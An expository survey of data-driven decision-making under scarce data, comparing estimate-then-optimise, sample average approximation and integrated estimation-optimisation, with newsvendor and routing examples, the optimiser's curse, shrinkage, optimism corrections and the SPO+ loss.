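# Estimate-then-optimise and integrated learning-and-optimisation when data are scarce

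## The decision problem and the ways of using data to solve it

Data-driven optimisation is the study of decisions whose results depend on an uncertain quantity that the decision-maker knows only through past data. A shop has to order stock before its customers arrive, and a courier has to pick a route before seeing the traffic. Both have records of earlier days, but often fewer than they would like. Researchers in operations research, statistics and machine learning developed much of the subject separately, under different names.

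The traditional method, estimate-then-optimise (ETO), has two stages. An analyst fits a statistical model to the records, then computes the decision that would be best if the fitted model were exactly true. The weakness of ETO is that a model can describe demand well overall and still lead to a poor order, because it is wrong in the one place that determines how much to order. Integrated learning-and-optimisation covers methods that do not separate the two tasks. *A Survey of Contextual Optimization Methods for Decision-Making under Uncertainty* (Sadana, Chenreddy and colleagues, 2023) traces the idea to work by Bengio in 1997 and describes a recent resurgence under several names.

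The choice of method hardly matters when the model is correct and data are unlimited. *Estimate-Then-Optimize versus Integrated-Estimation-Optimization versus Sample Average Approximation* (Elmachtoub, Lam and colleagues, 2023) proves that, under standard conditions, the main methods then all approach the best decision. With three observations, or even thirty, they can give different answers from the same data. Which answer is better depends partly on whether the model is correct, which the decision-maker usually cannot check.

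### The formal problem and a running example

Write w for the decision, z for the uncertain quantity and c(w, z) for the cost that results from the two together. The cost function is known. If z has the distribution P, the problem is to

minimise over w: v(w) = E[c(w, z)], with z drawn from P.

We call the best decision w*. The decision-maker has to choose without knowing P, using only n observations z₁, …, zₙ. The standard assumption is that these are independent draws from P and that the next z will also come from P.

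The newsvendor problem is the usual test case and the running example here. A newsvendor buys papers in the morning for 1 each, sells them during the day for 2 each, and discards whatever is left. If she orders w and demand turns out to be z, she sells the smaller of the two, so her profit is 2·min(w, z) − w. Her cost c(w, z) is the negative of this profit.

An additional paper costs 1 whether or not it sells, and brings in 2 if it does. Ordering more therefore raises expected profit as long as the probability of selling the additional paper is above one half, so the best order is the median of demand. At other prices, the same reasoning gives a different quantile. *Decision-Focused Learning* (Liu, 2026) derives the general rule that the probability of demand falling at or below the order should equal (price − cost)/price.

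Suppose now that demand follows an exponential distribution, in which small values are common and large ones rare, and which has a single parameter, its mean θ. The probability that demand exceeds w is then e^(−w/θ). Setting this to one half gives

w* = θ ln 2 ≈ 0.693θ.

Expected sales at this order are θ/2, for revenue of θ. Subtracting the purchase cost of θ ln 2 leaves a maximum expected profit of θ(1 − ln 2) ≈ 0.307θ. If mean demand is 10, she should order 6.93 papers (fractions are allowed) and can expect to earn 3.07. *Calibrated Data-Dependent Constraints with Exact Satisfaction Guarantees* (2023) uses the same cost, price and mean in an experiment that also limits expected unmet demand.

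### Judging a decision

The regret of a decision w is v(w) − v(w*), its true expected cost minus that of the best possible decision, so it is never negative. Computing regret requires knowing P. A researcher can measure it in a simulation or bound it in a theorem, but the newsvendor cannot compute her own because she does not know P.

She can compute the in-sample cost, which is the average cost a decision would have had on the observed data, but not the out-of-sample cost, which is the expected cost on new draws from P. Suppose mean demand is 10 and she has observed demands of 3, 8 and 16 on three days. An order of 8 would have earned −2, 8 and 8 on those days, an average of 4.67. Its expected profit on a new day is 3.01. The regret is small, about 0.055, but the in-sample figure is too high by more than half. An estimate from three observations can be too high or too low by chance, but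 using the same data to choose a decision and to value it also tends to make the decision look better than it is, a bias called optimism.

A decision computed from data is random because the data are, and so is its regret. Data from three other days would have led to a different order. Most comparisons of methods therefore use average regret over many possible samples. Elmachtoub and colleagues use a stricter standard, first-order stochastic dominance, under which one method beats another if, for every threshold, its regret is no more likely than the other's to exceed that threshold.

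### Three recipes

Sample average approximation (SAA) uses no model of the distribution. It replaces the unknown expectation with the average over the data and picks

w(SAA) = the w that minimises (1/n) Σ c(w, zᵢ).

For the newsvendor, this means ordering a quantile of the past demands, as Rudin and Vahn (2014) note in *The Big Data Newsvendor*. At her prices, that quantile is the sample median, so if past demands were 3, 8 and 16, she orders 8.

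The other two recipes start from a family of distributions P(θ), one for each value of a parameter θ (or of several parameters). For each θ, let w(θ) be the decision that would be best if P(θ) were the true distribution. In the running example, w(θ) = θ ln 2. The two recipes differ in how they select θ.

ETO selects it by a statistical criterion that ignores the cost function. The usual criterion is maximum likelihood, which picks the parameter under which the observed data are most probable:

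1. Find the θ that maximises (1/n) Σ log p(zᵢ; θ), where p is the probability density (or mass) function of P(θ).
2. Take the decision w(θ) for that θ.

For exponential demand the maximum-likelihood estimate of θ is the sample mean, here 9, and the order is 9 ln 2 ≈ 6.24.

Integrated estimation-optimisation (IEO) selects θ by the cost of the decision it implies:

1. For each candidate θ, compute the decision w(θ).
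2. Find the θ that minimises (1/n) Σ c(w(θ), zᵢ), the average cost of that decision on the observed data.
3. Take the decision w(θ) for that θ.

On the three demands, this gives θ ≈ 11.5 and an order of 8. The fitted "mean demand" of 11.5 is well above the observed average of 9. This can happen because IEO fits θ for the decision it produces, so the fitted value need not describe demand well.

IEO and SAA coincide in this example because every positive order is optimal for some θ, so the family rules out none of them. This is special to problems with one decision and one parameter. If the newsvendor sold ten papers and assumed that all ten had the same mean demand, IEO would have to order the same number of each, whereas SAA would order each paper's own sample median. *Optimizer's Information Criterion* (Iyengar, Lam and Wang, 2023) fits all three methods into one definition, in which SAA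 is the case where the parameter is the decision.

The recipes also differ in computing effort. SAA tends to be the easiest where it applies, according to Elmachtoub and colleagues. For the two model-based recipes, the effort depends on the family chosen, because sometimes the expected cost under P(θ) has no formula and the analyst has to simulate draws from the fitted model. IEO also has an optimisation problem nested inside the fitting step.

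Both ETO and IEO depend on the family of distributions. The family is well-specified if it contains the true distribution, so that P = P(θ₀) for some θ₀, and misspecified otherwise. The exponential family is well-specified for a newsvendor whose demand is exponential, even if she does not know the mean. If the distribution of her demand has two peaks, one for weekdays and one for weekends, the family is misspecified because no value of θ gives the true distribution. Misspecification does not always make the decision wrong, since some incorrect distributions have the correct median.

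### When a single forecast is enough

Many forecasting systems produce one number for each unknown, not a distribution. Predict-then-optimise is the variant of the two-stage method that passes this number to the optimiser, which solves the problem as if z were certain to equal it.

When the cost is linear in z, replacing the distribution of z with its mean does not change which decision is best, because E[c(w, z)] = c(w, E[z]). Suppose a courier wants the route with the lowest expected travel time. The time for a route is the sum of the times for its roads, so its expected time is the sum of their expected times, and the spread around them has no effect on which route is best. The mean is therefore the right thing to estimate, although an error in estimating it can still lead to the wrong route.

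For nonlinear costs that equality generally fails. Wang, Loke and Zuo (2026), in *Autocorrelated Optimize-via-Estimate*, stress that the resulting decision is then generally biased even when the forecast is unbiased. If the newsvendor has a perfect forecast of mean demand, θ, the optimiser treats demand as certain to equal θ and returns an order of θ. But her best order is 0.693θ. Ordering θ brings an expected profit of about 0.264θ, 14 per cent below the best, and more data will not help because the forecast of the mean is already perfect.

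The newsvendor would place the best order if the same optimiser were given a forecast of median demand instead. In some problems, however, no single forecast leads to the best decision. *Sufficient Decision Proxies for Decision-Focused Learning* (Schutte, Veviurko and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an investor who splits capital between a bank paying 5 per cent and shares whose return is equally likely to be anything from −100 to +170 per cent. To maximise expected logarithmic growth, the investor should put about 46.5 per cent in the bank. Yet given a single forecast of the share return, the optimiser puts everything in shares if the forecast is above 5 per cent and everything in the bank if it is below. If the forecast is exactly 5 per cent, all splits are equally good, so the optimiser has no reason to choose the right one. A single forecast can be enough if every feasible decision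 is the single best response to some forecast, which is true of the newsvendor's order but not of the investor's split.

Uncertainty in the constraints causes similar problems. Liu points out that a plan that is feasible when capacity equals its average may be infeasible in many of the cases that actually occur.

### Decisions that depend on context

The decision-maker often sees relevant information before choosing. Rudin and Vahn consider a newsvendor who knows the weather forecast, the day of the week and economic indicators when she places her order. These are called features, covariates or side information, and problems that include them are called contextual. The data are then pairs (xᵢ, zᵢ) of features and outcomes, and the task is to find a policy, a function w(x) that gives a decision for each x. The ideal policy minimises the expected cost under the conditional distribution of z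 given x.

ETO carries over directly: we fit a model of z given x, then optimise for the observed x. If the cost is linear in z, a regression that predicts the conditional mean of z is enough for the first stage. IEO also carries over, with the model's parameters θ chosen to minimise the average of c(w(xᵢ; θ), zᵢ) over the records.

SAA is harder to apply here because the analyst must now choose a whole function. If every past day had different features, a function could match each day's order to that day's demand and still be useless tomorrow, so the analyst has to restrict which functions are allowed. Rudin and Vahn use linear functions, in which the order is a weighted sum of the features, and choose the weights with the lowest average cost on past data. Sadana and colleagues call this approach decision rule optimisation. It maps features directly to decisions without modelling demand.

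Features make scarcity worse. Three hundred days of sales are a fair amount of data about demand, but perhaps only four of those days were rainy Saturdays during school holidays.

### Two meanings of "integrated"

The literature uses the word "integrated" for two quite different aims, and much confusion about small samples comes from running them together.

IEO chooses the model parameters θ whose decision would have had the lowest cost on the available sample. Decision rule optimisation and SAA also minimise cost on the sample, but without a model of the distribution.

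A finite-sample decision rule has another target. Let d be a rule that turns any data set of size n into a decision. The aim is to choose the entire rule so as to

minimise over d: E[c(d(z₁, …, zₙ), z)],

where the expectation runs over the new z and also over the samples z₁, …, zₙ that might have been drawn. A rule that chases accidents of the data does badly by this standard, because the accidents differ from sample to sample while the penalty for chasing them stays in the average. IEO is also a rule that turns data into a decision, so its performance over possible samples can be computed too. But IEO does not minimise that quantity.

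Manski (2019), in *Econometrics For Decision Making*, traces this second aim to Abraham Wald's statistical decision theory and complains that econometricians never embraced it. Liyanage and Shanthikumar (2005) brought it to inventory research in *A practical inventory control policy using operational statistics*. They described their method as "integrating the estimation and the optimization tasks", the same words that others now apply to IEO.

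The expectation depends on P, which is unknown, and no rule is best for every P. For example, always ordering 6.93 is optimal when mean demand is 10, but when mean demand is 100 it earns about 6.5, compared with a possible 30.7. Loke, Zhu and Zuo (2023), in *Optimize-via-Predict*, average performance over a neighbourhood of candidate distributions, and Wang and colleagues place a prior (a set of weights) on the possible parameter values. Operational statistics instead restricts the form of the rule. Any finite-sample rule therefore needs some outside assumption, just as ETO needs its family of models.

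### Names in use

The table matches the terms used here with others readers will meet. The matches are approximate because authors define the terms differently.

| Term used here | Other names |
|---|---|
| Sample average approximation (SAA) | Empirical optimisation; empirical risk minimisation |
| Estimate-then-optimise (ETO) | Sequential learning and optimisation; separated estimation and optimisation; plug-in, two-step or as-if optimisation |
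| Predict-then-optimise | Expected value-based model; deterministic proxy |
| Integrated estimation-optimisation (IEO) | Decision-focused learning; smart predict-then-optimise; task-based or end-to-end learning |
| Finite-sample decision rule | Operational statistics; operational data analytics; optimize-via-estimate |
| Regret | Optimality gap; excess risk |

Some of these labels are unreliable, so the formula that a method minimises is a better guide than its name. Many authors use "predict-then-optimise" for all two-stage methods, including those that estimate a full distribution. "End-to-end" sometimes refers to methods that model the uncertain quantity and sometimes to methods that map features directly to decisions. Liu lists operational statistics among the terms related to decision-focused learning. Sadana and colleagues credit Liyanage and Shanthikumar with introducing decision rule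 optimisation to operations research, but define it by average cost on the observed data.

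## How an optimiser turns estimation error into bad decisions

All these methods compute a decision from a sample, and a sample always differs by chance from the distribution it came from. For example, three unusually busy days in a sample can make demand look higher than it is. The optimiser then picks the decision that looks best on the sample, or under a model fitted to it. That decision may fit chance features of the sample and do worse on new draws.

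### Overspecialisation

Overspecialisation is a working term for this loss, not a standard one in the literature. To define it exactly, let d(z₁, …, zₙ) be the decision that a method makes from n observations, and let d∞ be the decision that the same method would settle on with unlimited data from the same distribution. Then

overspecialisation = E[v(d(z₁, …, zₙ))] − v(d∞),

where the expectation runs over the samples that might have been drawn. Accidents average out as data accumulate, so subtracting v(d∞) leaves the loss that comes from having a finite sample. The measure is less clean for a method that deliberately pulls its estimates towards an initial guess, because it then includes any harm from a bad guess.

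Misspecification causes a different loss, v(d∞) − v(w*), which more data cannot remove. If the newsvendor fits an exponential distribution to demand with two peaks, her orders may settle on the wrong quantity. Expected regret is the sum of this loss and overspecialisation.

An estimate is biased if its average over samples differs from the true value. Unbiased estimates can still lead to overspecialisation, and a well-chosen bias can reduce it.

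A forecast overfits when it follows noise in past data, which makes it less accurate on new data. The resulting errors do not always change the decision. For example, if two routes take 20 and 40 minutes, a courier whose forecasts are each wrong by five minutes still takes the faster one.

Optimism concerns how good a decision looks, whereas regret concerns how good it is. Measuring both in units of value, such as profit, and adding and subtracting the value of the best decision gives

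optimism = expected regret + (average estimated value of the chosen decision − true value of the best decision).

Under SAA the term in brackets is never negative, because SAA's decision performs at least as well on the sample as w* does, and the in-sample value of w* equals its true value on average. The optimism of SAA is therefore at least as large as its expected regret, and can be much larger.

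### The optimiser's curse

Suppose a firm can fund one of ten projects and has an unbiased estimate of the value of each. For a project picked in advance, the error is zero on average. But the firm funds the project with the highest estimate, and a project is more likely to rank first if its error is positive. The winner's estimate is therefore too high on average, even though each estimate is unbiased. James Smith and Robert Winkler named this the optimiser's curse in 2006. Economists also call it a winner's curse, and *Inference on Winners* (Andrews, Kitagawa and McCloskey, 2019) points out that it also makes conventional confidence intervals unreliable.

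Suppose all ten projects are worth 0 and their estimates have independent standard normal errors. The project with the highest estimate appears to be worth about 1.54 on average, because that is the expected value of the largest of ten such errors. Regret is still zero, since all the projects are equally good, so this example has considerable optimism but no overspecialisation.

Now suppose nine projects are worth 0, with the same errors as before, and the firm knows that the tenth is worth exactly 1. It picks a worthless project whenever the largest of the nine errors exceeds 1. This happens with probability 1 − Φ(1)⁹ ≈ 0.79, where Φ(1) ≈ 0.841 is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below 1. Each mistake loses the firm 1, so expected regret is also 0.79. All of this regret is overspecialisation, because with unlimited data the firm would see that the nine projects are worthless.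 On average, the chosen project looks worth 1.545 but is worth 0.211, so optimism is 1.334.

The damage depends on how far apart the options' true values are. Smith and Winkler (2007), in *Correction to: "The Optimizer's Curse"*, simulate three options whose estimates have errors of standard deviation 1. When the true values are equal, the expected disappointment (their name for optimism) is 0.85. When the values are 1 apart, it is 0.54 and the decision-maker chooses correctly 73 per cent of the time. When they are 2 apart, the figures are 0.21 and 92 per cent. The original simulation contained an error and gave disappointments of only 0.22 and 0.05 for the last two cases.

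Regret follows a different pattern. With two options and the same errors, it equals the gap between them times the probability of choosing the worse one. It is about 0.09 for a gap of 0.2, 0.24 for a gap of 1 and 0.05 for a gap of 3. The middle gap gives the largest regret of the three because mistakes are common but do little harm when the options are nearly equal, and are rare when the options are far apart.

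### Shrinkage and what it needs

The Bayesian remedy is to treat a high estimate with more suspicion the noisier it is. Suppose that before seeing any data, the analyst believes that the true values of the options are spread around a mean m with variance τ². This belief is the prior. If each estimate z has error variance σ², and everything is normally distributed, the expected true value given the estimate is

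m + [τ²/(τ² + σ²)] × (z − m).

The formula moves, or shrinks, each estimate towards m. The noisier the estimate, the further it moves, from hardly at all to almost all the way. The analyst then picks the option with the highest shrunken value.

Shrunken values are biased estimates of any particular option's true value, but they remove the expected disappointment if the prior is right. In that case, each option's shrunken value is its expected true value given all the data. This includes the top-ranked option, because the data determine which option that is.

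In the example with one option known to be worth 1, if the prior for the other nine has mean 0 and variance 1, the formula halves their estimates. One of them is then chosen only if its original estimate exceeds 2, and the chance of picking a worthless option falls from 79 to 19 per cent. But if the analyst wrongly centres the prior on 2, one of the nine is chosen whenever any of their original estimates exceeds 0, and the chance of picking a worthless option rises to 99.8 per cent.

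If all the estimates are equally noisy and share one prior, shrinkage preserves their order, so the same option wins, but with an estimated value closer to the prior mean. Shrinkage can change the choice when some estimates are noisier than others, or when there is an alternative of known value.

The analyst therefore needs a mean and a spread for the true values, and the error variance of each estimate. With many comparable options, the data can supply much of this, since the estimates show roughly where the true values centre and how widely they vary. A hierarchical Bayesian model does this formally by treating m and τ² as unknowns. Smith and Winkler used one, and *The optimizer's curse* (2026), a post on a Columbia University statistics blog, mentions an article with much the same remedy that the post's author published a year after theirs. *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid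 Shrinkage* (Mudd, Zaidi and colleagues, 2026) applies the idea to A/B tests, the randomised trials that companies use to choose between versions of a product.

### A correct model that still loses money

The newsvendor chooses an order quantity from a continuous range rather than from a few separate options, so it is less obvious how estimation error could hurt her. Suppose her demand is exponential with mean θ = 1 and she correctly fits an exponential model. The sample mean X̄ is an unbiased estimate of θ. ETO orders X̄ ln 2, which on average equals the best order, ln 2, but she still loses money compared with ordering ln 2 every time.

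An order of w brings an expected profit of 2(1 − e^(−w)) − w. To average this over samples, we need the distribution of X̄. The sum of n independent exponential demands has a gamma distribution with shape n, and dividing by n gives X̄ a gamma distribution with shape n and scale 1/n. For a variable of this kind,

E[e^(−tX̄)] = (1 + t/n)^(−n).

Setting t = ln 2 gives the expected profit of ETO:

2 − 2(1 + (ln 2)/n)^(−n) − ln 2.

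The best possible profit is 1 − ln 2 ≈ 0.307. Subtracting one from the other leaves

expected regret = 2(1 + (ln 2)/n)^(−n) − 1.

| Observations | Expected profit | Expected regret | Share of best profit lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.204 | 0.103 | 34% |
| 5 | 0.262 | 0.045 | 15% |
| 20 | 0.295 | 0.012 | 4% |

All these amounts scale with mean demand. If mean demand is 10 and she has three days of records, she loses 0.72 on average out of a possible 3.07.

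The loss arises because expected profit peaks at the best order and falls on either side. Errors in opposite directions cancel in the average order, but both reduce average profit. Near the peak, the loss is roughly half the curvature times the variance of the order. The curvature here is 1 and the variance is (ln 2)²/n, so regret is about 0.24/n once n is moderately large.

In this example, regret equals optimism. The fitted model predicts a profit of X̄(1 − ln 2) from the newsvendor's order. This averages 1 − ln 2, the best profit she could make if she knew θ, so the term in brackets in the formula for optimism is zero. Her profit forecast would therefore be right on average if she placed the best order. The equality depends on the estimate being unbiased and on the best profit being proportional to θ, so it is not a general rule.

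All of this regret is overspecialisation, because her orders approach the best one as data accumulate. *A practical inventory control policy using operational statistics* shows that, in the exponential case, ordering a different multiple of the sample mean earns more than estimating first and then maximising profit.

### Many unknowns, few observations of each

With a single unknown mean, twenty observations are enough to make the loss small, but large organisations often have a great many unknowns and only a few observations of each. Gupta and Rusmevichientong (2021), in *Small-Data, Large-Scale Linear Optimization with Uncertain Objectives*, call this the small-data, large-scale regime. They analyse what happens as the problem grows while the data on each unknown stay scarce, whereas the usual theory of data-driven optimisation assumes a problem of fixed size and a growing number of observations.

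Even a large data set can belong to this regime. Gupta, in *Optimization in the Small-Data, Large-Scale Regime*, describes an online retailer that sells hundreds of thousands of products per quarter. Even in its most popular categories, half of the product types had fewer than ten sales in the last quarter. A public data set of film ratings has 25 million entries, but 60 per cent of its films have ten ratings or fewer. Zhang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Inspired Pretrain-Then-Finetune for Small-Data, Large-Scale Optimization*, address this setting with a method modelled on how large language models are trained.

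*Debiasing In-Sample Policy Performance for Small-Data, Large-Scale Optimization* (Gupta, Huang and Rusmevichientong, 2021) gives an example equivalent to a firm that can accept or reject each of 100 projects, of which 14 are worth 1 each and 86 are worth −1 each. The firm has three noisy observations of each project, with error variance 2. SAA accepts every project whose average observation is positive. On average, the accepted projects appear to be worth a total of 18.36, more than the 14 that a firm with perfect knowledge could earn, but their true total value is only 2.97.

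With 10,000 projects in the same proportions, all of these totals would be 100 times larger, and SAA would still lose the same share of the attainable value. The law of large numbers makes the total loss predictable here, but only more observations of each project would reduce it.

SAA can even do worse than choosing at random. Gupta gives an example equivalent to choosing 1 per cent of a very large set of items. Half the items are worth 1 and have estimates with error variance 1, while the other half are worth nothing and have estimates with error variance 100. Nearly all the highest estimates belong to worthless items, because their errors vary more. SAA's selection is therefore worth almost nothing, whereas a random selection is worth half of the best possible value.

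Shrinkage would avoid this particular problem. With a prior mean of 0.5 and variance of 0.25, which match the true values, the formula moves the noisiest estimates almost all the way to 0.5. Nearly all the items with the highest shrunken estimates are then valuable.

But knowing which estimates are noisy does not fully solve the problem. Gupta reports a theorem about problems in which every unknown is either +1 or −1 and the estimates have error variance 1. For any method, there is a problem of this kind on which it achieves less than 84.2 per cent of the value attainable with perfect knowledge. An estimate of this quality has the wrong sign 16 per cent of the time, however many other unknowns there are. It would be unreasonable to judge methods in this regime by whether they approach the value attainable with perfect knowledge. Gupta and Rusmevichientong instead compare a method with the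 best policy in a given class, the one that someone who knew the true values would choose.

Their paper shows that two common refinements of SAA may also perform poorly. One is robust optimisation, which chooses the decision with the best worst case over a set of plausible values. It can be too cautious, as the example of the 100 projects shows. Suppose the firm sets a lower bound for the value of each project, low enough that all 100 bounds hold together with 95 per cent probability, and accepts a project only if its bound is positive. A project then passes only if its observations average more than about 2.7. Only 2 per cent of the good projects pass, and the firm earns about 0.28, less than a tenth of what it earns with SAA. With more projects, the bounds would have to be lower still. Other robust methods are less cautious, but in this case protecting against estimation error reduces the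 firm's earnings more than the error itself does.

The other refinement is regularisation, which adds a penalty to discourage extreme decisions. It is hard to decide how large the penalty should be. Gupta proves that if a class of policies includes SAA, choosing the policy with the best in-sample value leads back to SAA, which means using no penalty at all.

Gupta and Rusmevichientong's alternative is to take a class of policies, such as those that shrink the estimates by different amounts, and choose the one with the best estimated out-of-sample value, after correcting that estimate for optimism. They study two such classes for linear problems, one based on shrinkage and the other on regularisation. For both, they prove that the gap between the chosen policy and the best in its class vanishes as the number of unknowns grows, even if the amount of data on each stays fixed.

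This is possible because having many unknowns makes a policy much easier to judge, even though it doesn't make any one estimate more accurate. The errors in valuing a policy are spread over thousands of items and largely cancel. In the 100-project example, shrinking every average towards the overall mean of −0.72 by the formula above means accepting only projects whose average exceeds about 1. That earns about 6.4, more than twice as much as SAA. The firm does not know the right amount of shrinkage in advance, but it can estimate that one number from 100 projects much more accurately than it can estimate the value of any one project.

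Gupta and Kallus (2019), in *Data-Pooling in Stochastic Optimization*, consider a firm that solves thousands of unrelated problems, each with limited data. They prove that combining the data can do better than solving each problem separately, even when the analyst assumes no structure that links the problems, and they propose a method for doing so called Shrunken-SAA.

### Correcting the in-sample value

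The usual way to estimate out-of-sample value is cross-validation, which sets some data aside, computes the decision from the rest, and values it on the data set aside. This removes the optimism, but it values a decision computed from less data than the firm has, which is a problem when data are scarce. In the 100-project example, the firm has three observations of each project, and Gupta and colleagues leave out one at a time. Cross-validation then puts the value of SAA at −1.86, which implies that the firm should reject every project, when SAA actually earns 2.97. The estimate is almost exactly right for a policy computed from two observations, whose true value is −1.87, but the third observation makes a large difference.

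Cross-validation does better when the candidate policies are fixed before the data arrive, such as rankings of items by a given weighted sum of their features. Leaving out data cannot worsen such a policy because it was not fitted to data. Gupta proves that cross-validation selects nearly the best policy from a finite set of these when the number of unknowns is large.

The alternative is to use all the data for the decision and subtract an estimate of the optimism. At first this looks impossible, because optimism depends on the errors and the firm does not observe them. Gupta and Rusmevichientong get round this with Stein's lemma, a result about normal distributions. If z is normal with mean μ and variance σ², then for any suitable function g,

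E[(z − μ)g(z)] = σ² E[g′(z)].

Let g(z) be the decision about an item as a function of its own estimate. The left side is then that item's contribution to optimism, error times decision. The right side does not involve the unknown μ and depends only on how strongly the decision responds to the estimate. To approximate it:

1. Raise the estimate of one item by a small amount h, solve the problem again and record the decision about that item.
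2. Lower the estimate by h and do the same.
3. Divide the difference between the two decisions by 2h and multiply by σ².
4. Repeat for every item and add up the results.

Of the 100 projects, only those whose average is within h of zero would change from rejected to accepted. SAA's optimism is large when many projects are this close to zero, because noise can change whether they are accepted.

A small h gives little bias but makes the correction noisy, because it depends on only a few borderline items. Gupta works out how to balance bias and noise in the simplest case, where the decisions about the N items do not constrain one another and there is a finite set of policies to choose from. With a suitable h, the shortfall from the best policy in the class grows no faster than N^(2/3). The total value usually grows in proportion to N, so the shortfall as a share of that value goes to zero as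 N grows.

Gupta and colleagues later proposed another method, the variance gradient correction, which tracks the estimated value of the best decision rather than the decision itself. It adds a little random noise to one estimate at a time and measures how much the optimal value appears to improve. The optimiser turns this added noise into apparent value in the same way as the noise already in the data, so the size of the improvement indicates how optimistic the original estimate is. For the 100 projects, the corrected value is 2.95, against a true value of 2.97.

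A slight change in the amount of shrinkage can flip some decisions and make Stein's correction jump, whereas the optimal value changes gradually. This smoothness is a practical advantage because it makes neighbouring policies easier to compare and choose among.

Gupta and colleagues tested the method on a plan to send defibrillators by drone to people in cardiac arrest in Ontario. The optimiser decides which of 31 candidate sites should have drones and when to dispatch one, using uncertain estimates of how much time a drone would save over an ambulance. Their correction selected a policy that saved 1.43 per cent more time overall than the one selected by cross-validation. For patients more than 600 seconds from a depot it saved 13.8 per cent more, and for nearer ones it did less than 1 per cent worse. The researchers estimated ambulance times from real response records, but they simulated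 the cardiac arrest locations from a pattern fitted to eight years of past cases and calculated drone times from straight-line distance at an assumed speed. They also drew the estimation errors from a normal distribution, as their theory assumes, which somewhat favours the method.

IEO, by contrast, picks the parameters with the best in-sample cost and makes no correction. The variance gradient correction does not remove every source of optimism, however. If a policy uses the data only through a few fitted parameters, such as regression weights, the correction is zero at each fixed value of those parameters. Any optimism comes from the fitting, and Gupta and colleagues use separate bounds to show that this optimism is small when there are many unknowns and the policy class is simple.

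Both corrections require roughly normal errors, with variances that the analyst knows or can estimate, and an objective that is linear in the unknown quantities. Gupta and colleagues leave nonlinear objectives as an open question. The corrections also require a large problem, because each correction is itself an estimate and becomes reliable only when its errors can cancel over many items. They would therefore be unreliable for a newsvendor with one product and three days of sales.

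## Fitting a model to decision cost instead of prediction error

Integrated estimation-optimisation (IEO) fits a model by the cost of its decisions. The argument for it depends on how prediction errors affect those decisions. Most of the theory concerns costs that are linear in the unknown quantity, such as the total time of a route. Liu explains that these problems are easier to analyse because choosing a decision requires only a forecast of the mean.

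### The argument for IEO

The argument rests on two premises. The first is that fitted models are imperfect. For example, an analyst may fit a straight line to a curved relationship because there are too few data to support anything richer. The second is that errors of the same size can do different amounts of harm. When two routes take 20 and 40 minutes, errors of five minutes do no harm, but when they take 20 and 22, an error of three can send the courier the wrong way. So if a model has to make errors, it is better for them to fall where they don't affect the decision.

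Suppose a motorway always takes 36 minutes and a side road takes x² minutes, where x is a traffic index that is equally likely to take any value from 0 to 12. The side road is faster when x is below 6. An analyst who does not know the formula fits a straight line to past times on the side road. With plenty of data, least squares (which minimises the average squared prediction error) gives the line 12x − 24. This line reaches 36 at x = 5, so a courier who relies on it takes the motorway when x is between 5 and 6, and loses an average of 5.7 minutes on those trips. More data will not help, because 12x − 24 is already the straight line with the smallest average squared error.

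Lowering the line by 12 minutes gives 12x − 36, which puts the threshold at 6. The root-mean-square prediction error rises from 10.7 to 16.1 minutes, but every decision is right.

Simulations show the same effect. *Smart "Predict, then Optimize"* (Elmachtoub and Grigas, 2017) compared the two ways of fitting on shortest-path problems and found that the advantage of fitting to decisions generally grew as the model became more misspecified. A linear model fitted to decisions even beat a random forest, a flexible method that averages many decision trees, when the true relationship was highly nonlinear. *PyEPO* (Tang and Khalil, 2022) describes a software library for these methods. On its simulated shortest-path task, models trained on decisions had low decision error, especially with large training sets, but higher prediction error.

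In the online supplement to *Decision-Driven Regularization*, Loke, Tang and colleagues make a slightly different argument about finding the cheapest of many items. Suppose each item's cost depends linearly on one feature, plus noise. A fitted line is most accurate in the middle of the data and least accurate at the ends, where its standard error is about twice as large if the feature values are evenly spread. The cheapest items are at one end, so the buyer relies on the line where it is least accurate. Loke and colleagues suggest accepting larger errors on expensive items, which nobody will buy, in return for smaller errors on cheap ones.

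Giving up accuracy on the expensive items does not always improve accuracy on the cheap ones. In their example the relationship is linear. If the noise is also normal with constant variance, least squares has the smallest variance of any unbiased estimate at every value of the feature, so the analyst can do better on the cheap items only by accepting some bias. The case for IEO is therefore much stronger when the model is misspecified, as in the motorway example.

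Liu applies the same reasoning to collecting data. If the analyst can choose which days to record, days with x near 6 are more useful than days with x near 12, when the motorway is obviously faster.

### The SPO loss and its missing gradient

For linear costs, let z be the list of unknown costs, such as the time for each road, and let w be a decision, such as which roads to take. The total cost z·w is the sum of the costs of the chosen roads. Write w(ẑ) for the decision that the optimiser returns when given the forecast ẑ. Elmachtoub and Grigas define the smart predict-then-optimise (SPO) loss as

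SPO(ẑ, z) = z·w(ẑ) − z·w(z).

This loss is the extra cost of acting on the forecast ẑ when the actual costs are z. If several decisions tie under the forecast, its main definition counts the worst one. Without this rule, a model could score perfectly by forecasting zero cost for every road, which would make all routes tie.

Unlike regret, the SPO loss compares a decision with the best one in hindsight, so even a perfect forecast of the mean can have a positive average SPO loss. Average SPO loss and regret differ by the same amount for every model, so the choice between them does not affect which model is best. When the cost is linear and the model makes a single forecast, IEO means choosing the model with the lowest average SPO loss on past data.

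That model is hard to find. Neural networks and many other models learn by gradient descent, which repeatedly makes small changes to the parameters in the direction that reduces the loss. Suppose routes A and B actually take 20 and 40 minutes. The SPO loss is 0 if A is forecast to be faster and 20 if B is. Changing a wrong forecast by a minute usually doesn't change which route is forecast to be faster, so the loss stays at 20 and its gradient is zero, which gives gradient descent no direction in which to change the parameters.

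Larger problems have the same difficulty. Liu describes the space of possible forecasts as divided into cones, one for each corner of the feasible region, with every forecast inside a cone leading to the same decision. The loss is therefore constant within a cone and can jump at its boundary. Multiplying every value in a forecast by the same positive number never changes the decision, so the loss does not depend on the forecast's overall scale.

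Finding the best model without gradients is also hard in general. Elmachtoub and Grigas show that sorting items into two classes is a special case of their framework, in which the SPO loss counts the misclassified items. Minimising that count is NP-hard in many cases, so no known algorithm solves every large instance quickly.

### A convex substitute

Elmachtoub and Grigas therefore train on a different loss, SPO+, which is never smaller than the SPO loss and is convex in the forecast, so that for a linear model any local minimum is also a global one. They derive it in three steps:

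1. Write the SPO loss as a maximum over the decisions that are optimal under the forecast, including a term αẑ·w that cancels out for those decisions. Then let the maximum run over all feasible decisions, which can only increase it.
2. Set α = 2.
3. Replace the lowest predicted cost, ẑ·w(ẑ), with the predicted cost of the decision that is best in hindsight, ẑ·w(z), which is at least as high.

The result is

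SPO+(ẑ, z) = max over w of [(z − 2ẑ)·w] + 2ẑ·w(z) − z·w(z).

With two routes this becomes much simpler. If A takes 20 minutes and B takes 40, let g be the predicted time for B minus the predicted time for A. Then

SPO+ = max(0, 20 − 2g).

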